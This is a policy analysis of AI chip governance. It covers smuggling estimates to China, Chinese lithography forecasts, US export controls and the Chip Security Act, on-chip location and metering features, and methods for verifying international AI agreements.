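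Investigators miss some smuggling, so Epoch AI scales up the detected amount. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate and under 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, with a median of about 25%, partly because investigators detect similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimate using this method is 530,000.

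Epoch AI estimates arrivals by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers import without going through these sellers, for a total of about 700,000.

The two results are close, but both ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap anyway. Both also rely on some of the same cases. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are somewhat lower but compatible. They provide little independent confirmation, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS and ChinaTalk built on the same CNAS figures.

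Even 1.6 million H100-equivalents would be about a third of what Google owns. The US therefore still dominates compute, but smuggling has probably put hundreds of thousands of chips where neither Nvidia nor the US government can easily check on them.

### China's own lithography machines

China's progress in making chips depends heavily on lithography. Without EUV machines, its factories print their most advanced chips with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that focuses light through a thin film of water. By printing a single layer of the chip in several passes, they can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC first produced in 2018. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that this technique has brought China close to the next major generation, 5 nanometres, but that the resulting chips are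 larger and have more defects.

ASML makes nearly all the world's immersion DUV machines. In July 2026 reports emerged that a Chinese state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun making its own. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives planned output as about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML installs in a typical year. Chinese chipmakers will use Aishengna's first machines for testing. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and the company has not confirmed the reports or shown a machine in public.

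The Chinese EUV prototype produces EUV light but has not yet printed a chip. The government wants it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Separately, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026, while ASML's production machines use sources of about 600 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the start-up's source three to five years from mass production.

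A prototype can precede commercial use by more than a decade. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but TSMC did not begin using EUV commercially until 2019. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) therefore forecast when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial production, and they draw on ASML's history to do so.

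One method measures how long the world's chip industry took to develop a technology and adds that time to the year China started. The industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre production. China's main lithography company, SMEE, was founded in 2002, so this method estimates that China will reach the same point in 2032. The other method matches China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML model, then adds the time ASML's technology took to get from that model to the same goal.

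| Goal | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7-nanometre chips | Industry history | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| DUV for 7-nanometre chips | Matching machines | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | Industry history | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | Matching machines | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

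Low and colleagues conclude that forecasts should start from the mid 2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. These dates are based on a single company's experience, and the choice of starting year alone moves some results by six years. China might be faster because it knows which approaches worked for ASML, has hired former ASML engineers and can take older machines apart. AI could also speed up the research, though Low and colleagues treat the size of that effect as a large source of uncertainty. China could also be slower, because its chipmakers and suppliers are less experienced than the world-leading ones ASML worked with.

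Other forecasts are shorter, at least for DUV. Analysts at the bank UBS think China will mass-produce immersion DUV machines within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They do not expect a viable Chinese alternative to EUV within a decade, which fits the longer forecast. The DUV forecasts may differ partly because they concern different milestones, since a factory can mass-produce DUV machines before anyone uses them to make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years, so his prediction is compatible with commercial use in the 2040s.

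These dates leave little time for slow governance projects. If work on chip metering began now and took the five and a half to eight years that Ansari cites, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is before the forecast dates for Chinese EUV, but by then China may already be making many more 7-nanometre chips with its own DUV machines.

### The American controls of late 2026

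American policy is still mostly about denying China chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access closed a large legal gap that had generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion, and may have had in mind cases like Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and has data centres in Malaysia.

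Congress may go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the final text.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and give allies 150 days to align their own rules. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. After negotiations, the bill would instead require those companies to get American permission. The Chip Security Act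 would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, and is the only one of the three bills mainly intended to create a safeguard that could remain useful once the chip supply is less concentrated.

The administration has sent mixed signals about chip restrictions. Days after BIS issued the remote-access rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). China objected to the three bills in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

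### Whether controls slow or speed Chinese substitution

Export controls limit how many advanced chips China has today. No EUV machine has legally entered the country, and China still makes its most advanced chips on imported ASML machines. If the United States refused permission to service those machines, Chinese output could fall well before domestic replacements were ready.

The controls also give Chinese toolmakers customers they previously struggled to find. SMEE developed a DUV machine for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold almost none, because ASML's machines produced more working chips and ran faster. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has since begun testing one. Having customers helps toolmakers improve their machines, because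 they can see how the machines perform in real production.

Chinese chip factories bought about 10% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2022, when the United States introduced its broad export controls, and 35% in 2025, according to China's semiconductor industry association. The domestic share passed 40% for machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films on them, but was only 18% for lithography machines, and those were mostly for less advanced uses. The controls seem to have helped Chinese companies replace foreign etching and deposition machines, which are easier to make, while leaving advanced lithography out of reach.

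It is unclear how much of this growth the controls caused. China founded SMEE to build DUV machines in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015, years before the main American restrictions. Since the end of 2025 it has also required new factory capacity to use at least 50% domestic equipment, which would create demand even if the United States lifted every control. In the market for AI chips, both governments' policies helped Huawei overtake Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then imposed its own limits on H20 imports.

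Nobody has a reliable estimate of when China would have become self-sufficient without controls. Controls most likely reduce China's compute now but bring forward the day when it no longer needs foreign equipment. That is a good tradeoff for a government that expects the greatest danger in the next few years, but a worse one for a government counting on the chokepoint to last until 2035.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

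The installed base is all AI chips already sold and in use. A rule about new chips, such as a requirement to report their location, does not change the installed base unless someone can add the feature to older chips through software.

Suppose every new chip carries the feature from now on, and none of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 does. If the stock triples each year, it reaches 60 million, then 180 million, then 540 million. The old chips' share falls to 33%, 11% and 4%. If a rival without the feature supplies a fraction r of all new chips, and the stock multiplies by g each year, the share without the feature after n years is

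r + (1 − r) ÷ gⁿ

| Yearly growth of the stock | Rival's share of new chips | Without the feature after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | H100-equivalents without it after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0 | 33% | 11% | 4% | 20 million |
| 2× | 0 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 20 million |
| 1.5× | 0 | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20 million |
| 3× | 10% | 40% | 20% | 13% | 72 million |
| 2× | 10% | 55% | 33% | 21% | 34 million |
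| 3× | 30% | 53% | 38% | 33% | 176 million |

The falling percentages in the top rows are reassuring only for dangers that depend on who has the most compute. If a tenth of the old chips failed or went out of use each year, almost 15 million H100-equivalents would remain after three years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each chip could also do 3³ = 27 times as much towards a given capability by then. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370, and the run's power draw would fall from about 12.5 megawatts to less than half a megawatt, which is much easier to hide. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could in principle do work that would take nearly 18 million today.

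Delay therefore has a lasting effect. If governments wait two years while the stock triples annually, 180 million H100-equivalents will lack the feature instead of 20 million. The percentage of the stock without the feature will fall just as fast once the rule begins, so it would not show the difference.

A rival supplier that leaves out the feature poses a different problem. However fast the stock of chips grows, the share without the feature cannot fall below the rival's share of new production. A world average also hides where those chips are. Chinese companies own only a small part of the world's compute, but Huawei already supplies more of their compute than Nvidia does. A feature found only on American chips would cover less and less of China's compute, so an agreement between the two countries would need China to put a comparable feature on Huawei's chips or accept some other way of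 checking them.

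## What engineering studies show about governance features on chips

Governance features on chips range from location checks, which Nvidia already offers in software, to sealed processors that exist only as designs. The features closest to use mainly help the United States enforce its export controls. Features that could support a treaty will take years longer, and by then China may be making comparable chips that lack them.

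### How a chip can prove where it is

Ping-based location verification uses the speed of a chip's reply to work out how far away it can be. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it, and the verifier has a matching public key. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
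3. The server uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed this challenge.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed. The message has to go there and back, so a 10-millisecond round trip gives these limits:

at the speed of light: 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

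in fibre: 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The 1,500 km limit holds for any kind of connection, while the 1,000 km limit assumes fibre all the way. If the server is in Singapore, either limit rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and the chip's own processing all add time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit, so a chip in Malaysia can look as if it might be in China. Delay cannot make a chip in China look as if it is in Malaysia, provided the private key has stayed inside the chip.

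*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares two ways to locate a chip: timing its replies to servers, and GPS, which is more precise but easier to falsify. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. To confirm that a chip was within 32 km, a single server would need a reply in about a third of a millisecond, so the server would have to be close to the chip. This matters near borders, because a 3-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would show only that the chip was within 300 km, an area that includes part of southern China.

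The same think tank's study found that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap. According to Ansari, it estimated that setting up and maintaining the system, with several dozen servers around the world, would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the keys and sign replies, so many chips sold years ago could probably take part after a software update.

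Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That objection may not matter much, because export enforcement needs only occasional checks. The article's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who uses or controls it, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

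### CSET's comparison of five methods

Three CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared pings with other ways of locating exported chips. They looked at physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes pings, GPS and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), lists their four criteria for a method: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four, and every other method fell short on security.

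The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what inspections and pings would cost in each and how many diverted chips they would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The conclusion therefore does not depend on a single guess about costs or smuggling, although every scenario shares the model's omissions.

The simulation cannot show how much smuggling pings would prevent. Feldgoise expects them to deter some smugglers by raising their costs, but calls the size of that effect unknowable. He says pings have "serious limitations" and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Inspections require staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. Pings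 could help BIS decide where to send its few investigators.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version required security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, using techniques feasible when the law was enacted.

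That wording leaves the Commerce Department a lot of discretion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and pings. The act could therefore take full effect without requiring any chip to answer a ping. It also gives chip designers little reason to develop new techniques, because the one-year requirement covers only those that already work.

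Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. A year does seem to be enough for simple checks. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents several that governments could put in place in about that time.

Detecting diversion, as the committee requires, does not involve switching chips off. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the bill, says ping software would create no back door or kill switch and would not reveal what a chip was computing.

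The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of the magazine's 12 November report, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

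On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

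The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each matched two and a half H100s, together they would make up only a little over 1% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Most of the experience so far comes from customers who had no obligation to use the software, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform against an owner with something to hide. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling on its own (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

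Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Faisal notes that Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century. If the act becomes law this month with the committee's deadline intact, the first requirements will be due by December 2027.

### Metering and licences that expire

A location check cannot show whether a chip is training a model or how large that model is. Compute metering would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that could do this, and adapting them would be the cheapest approach. But engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

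Another design would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block would control a piece of essential circuitry and hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop that circuitry until it received a new licence. A block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that protecting the blocks against physical attack would raise this figure.

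If a regulator gave each H100 an allowance of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough for 30 days at peak speed, a cluster of 10,000 chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it needed new licences. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on that cluster would use nearly four allowances per chip, so the regulator would have three chances to stop it. A cluster of 40,000 chips could finish the same run on its first allowance. The regulator would therefore need to know how large each cluster was, or issue much smaller allowances.

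A simple meter also counts every operation the same way, so a chip that spent the month answering customers' questions would use up its allowance as fast as one training a model. To find out how much compute went into a particular model, someone would have to combine trustworthy records from every chip used to train it.

Offline licensing is a milder way to enforce a limit. In a proposal by RAND, a US research organisation, a chip would run at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. The chip would need a new signed licence from time to time, but not a permanent internet connection. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way, which suggests the basic method works commercially. But Intel's customers want to unlock features they have paid for, whereas a government licence would have to work against owners who wanted to avoid it.

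### Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design. It puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it.

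Guarantee processors in different enclosures could also combine their records. A developer could then prove that training a model took less than an agreed amount of compute without revealing the exact figure, the training data or the model. This would ease the fear, also raised by the Baruch Plan, that inspections expose unrelated secrets.

The same hardware could enforce rules, such as pausing a large training run until the developer has tested the model or several governments have approved the run. Either the chip's owner or a group of states could set the rules. To keep the rules and security current, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless its software was updated regularly, such as every three months.

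If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would erase the keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep it separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Compulsory updates weaken that safeguard, because anyone who controlled the updates could stop the chips by withholding the next one.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance the chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor. That loss would matter to buyers who could get a rival's chip without it.

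### Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms

Ansari reviewed policy and engineering research and rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. Seven monitor compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some have several versions with different ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
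| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Compute metering, hardware off-switches, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Joint control of training runs by several parties, limits built into chips on how fast they can communicate |

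Nothing in the top row requires any change to a chip.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. This is partly because the government being checked controls the chips and may want to cheat, so its treaty partners need evidence that stays reliable even if it does. Unlike a domestic regulator, they cannot demand a cloud company's records or punish it for lying. Physical inspection is the main exception, because it is ready now and arms-control treaties already rely on it, but inspectors cannot watch every chip all the time.

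The ratings come from published research, not hardware tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The field is small, and Onni Aarne co-wrote the think tank's location study, the guarantee-processor proposal and the study behind the usual estimate of lead times. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. Sastry and colleagues were more sceptical, calling remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

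### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

A tamper-proof device would keep working as intended whatever its owner did to it. A tamper-evident device may fail, but interference leaves traces that an inspector can find. Petrie and colleagues aim for an enclosure that can resist even governments. Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is a better standard for treaties, and compares it to the way IAEA inspectors work.

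How much protection a chip needs depends on who might tamper with it. Against companies and criminals, the protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A government with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but repeating this on thousands of chips would be very expensive. Ansari worries more about interference during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. This is why Petrie and colleagues want open designs and a supply chain that all parties can monitor.

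Suppose a country has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If they always recognise tampering, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the country altered only 100 chips, the chance would fall to about 26%. It could do less with so few chips, though better algorithms make each one more useful every year.

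Tamper-evidence works only if inspectors can reach the chips and have a complete list of them, because they would not sample chips that were never registered. Current hardware meets neither standard. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company's software, but they do not protect the chip from an owner who can physically open it.

### Why hardware takes so long

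Aarne and colleagues estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to spread. If work began now, the first chips with metering would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year until then, it would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to between 113 million and 640 million, all without metering.

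These estimates include time for engineering and replacement but not for politics. The Chip Security Act has spent 19 months in Congress, longer than the shortest estimate for developing a meter, even though it would require only techniques that already work. A requirement to redesign every AI chip would probably meet more resistance.

Commercial demand could shorten the wait. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and cloud customers want to keep their data private. Chip designers have responded with confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a chip is working on it. A guarantee processor would need much of the same technology. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet work across several chips, although the company had suggested its next generation would.

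### Keys, updates and reasons to keep a feature

Once buyers can choose another supplier, a feature's usefulness depends partly on who holds its keys. For a location check, Nvidia could give an international body a list of its chips' public keys. The body could then keep checking those chips for as long as they ran, even if Nvidia lost its market or stopped cooperating. It could also check other designers' chips, including Huawei's, if they held a key and could sign a reply.

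Licences are harder to hand over because whoever holds the signing key can decide which chips keep working. In the security-block design, the manufacturer would build the matching public key permanently into each chip, which would make it hard for anyone to replace, including a treaty body. The United States could give such a body its signing key, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets another state switch off their chips, and notes that the IAEA has no such power over nuclear plants.

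Petrie and colleagues would let several governments share control, so that no single one could stop the chips or change the rules. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. A system that needed every government's approval would give each a veto, and if one stopped responding, everyone's chips might stop.

Updates involve a similar trade-off. If researchers break an encryption method built into the hardware, owners may have to replace the chips. Software updates can fix many other flaws, but someone has to keep writing them for as long as the chips are in use, and owners have to trust whoever does. An open design would help, because other engineers could check the updates and take over the work if the original supplier dropped out.

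Owners also need a reason to keep the feature switched on. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Fleet Intelligence is free and lets customers monitor their chips' performance. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* links location checks to efforts against both counterfeits and smuggling. But neither a licence that can expire nor the Clipper chip gives the owner any benefit over an unrestricted product.

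Guarantee processors could offer buyers something more valuable, access to the best models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could let another country run its best model on sealed chips inside that country. The country could use the model privately, and the developer would know that nobody could copy it or remove its safeguards. Buyers might then prefer chips with guarantee processors even when they could buy others, as long as the developers of the best models required them.

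## What detection studies show about verifying AI agreements

Even a chip that recorded its own use perfectly would give inspectors no information about chips they did not know existed. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would therefore need verification that covered undeclared chips as well as declared ones.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide the work of such a regime into three tasks:

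- keep monitored chips within the rules
- bring new chips under monitoring as factories make them
- find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Failing at any one of these can defeat the whole agreement. A country that can hide 50,000 chips doesn't need to cheat at a site with inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focused mostly on the monitored chips.

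### Checking what declared chips do

Monitoring starts with companies declaring which AI chips they own, where they keep them and what they run on them. A registry lists the chips, and inspectors then visit to count them and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) catalogue dozens of methods and conclude that most need years of research. Physical inspections could start immediately, and giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

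A count of chips does not show what they compute. One way to check is to repeat a sample of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector can pick one at random, continue the training with the declared data and code, and see whether the result roughly matches the next copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing this on a cluster that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply and run the machines, while the inspected side would control what information left the building. A developer might still fake the saved copies, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

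Repeating declared work can confirm that it took place, but other work may have taken place too, so inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Electricity use is an obvious clue because every computation consumes some. However, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that power readings alone are a poor guide. The energy needed for one operation depends on the format and values of the numbers and on the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If honest work could plausibly use anything from 60 to 100 units of energy, an operator who does it with 60 can use the other 40 for hidden work, and the total will look normal.

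Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, to calculate how much hidden work a power reading might not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a simpler, faster format. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator faced several other restrictions. If that held for H100s, a site with 100,000 of them could still hide the full output of 5,900 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days.

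Electrical measurements seem better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering requests. He set up software to flag any current that looked different. The software flagged almost all hidden training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work.

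If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the first recordings, that prototype may miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong. The test also used a single chip and a small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the software. Kimpson describes two other prototypes from 2026 that learned from labelled examples of training instead. Both recognised training with at least 97% accuracy, but did much worse against some disguises that were not in those examples.

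Inspectors could also use network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared work should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a gateway, but only as a schematic design. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips, and inspectors could not interpret encrypted traffic without the key.

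Limiting the connections between chips would be cheaper. Chips running a model for users send out little more than text, while chips training a model together exchange huge numbers of updates. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The group could serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

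### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Their analysis covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months and draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
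| Security features on chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Flaws in the hardware may be impossible to fix after manufacture | Some features on sale; not secure enough for a treaty |
| Network taps | Devices compare chips' traffic with declared work | Best versions need redesigned hardware | Designs |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Measurements and repeated samples account for chips' time | Leaves a margin in which work can hide | Small prototypes |
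| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | In use for other purposes |

The verification layers that rely on people need the least preparation, and they also protect the technical layers. Tampering with thousands of chips would require engineers, and any of them might reveal it. Governments could let inspectors meet regularly with employees in private, and could offer rewards for reporting violations. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those companies had no reason to keep their teams small, but a secret project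 would, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until the technology improves. They are more hopeful about the long run because they could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But an outline is weak evidence that a method will work against a government trying to defeat it. Ansari, for example, rates cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model as still needing research, years after computer scientists first proposed it.

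### How small a hidden data centre can be

Sensors on declared chips will not find a data centre that its owner has kept secret. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for each detection method's enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold below which the method stops working. For satellite images, this threshold depends mostly on cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | What is visible from outside |
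|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The main test is a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies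 may be able to do better.

Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than knowing which places to photograph. Analysts can learn a great deal about a known site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that one data centre in Nebraska holds chips equal to 199,000 H100s. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its search may miss many sites below 100 MW, because no news report or database mentions them. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail, even though most American owners are not hiding anything.

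Deliberate concealment raises the limit further. An owner can put the chips underground, or generate power on site so that no electricity company sees the demand. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether thermal, acoustic or visual surveillance could detect chips on the seabed. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build such a site, so whoever ordered one would risk exposure by the builder's staff. They therefore treat satellite images as a supplement that makes cheating harder, and do not count them as a layer.

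### Searching the electricity grid

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity records could reveal a 100-chip site, because millions of American businesses use that much power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, at least where a government is searching its own territory and trusts the meters. He considers sites of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's proposed agreement would leave unmonitored. Such a site would use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes. It would also run day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load, and inspectors could visit buildings like these.

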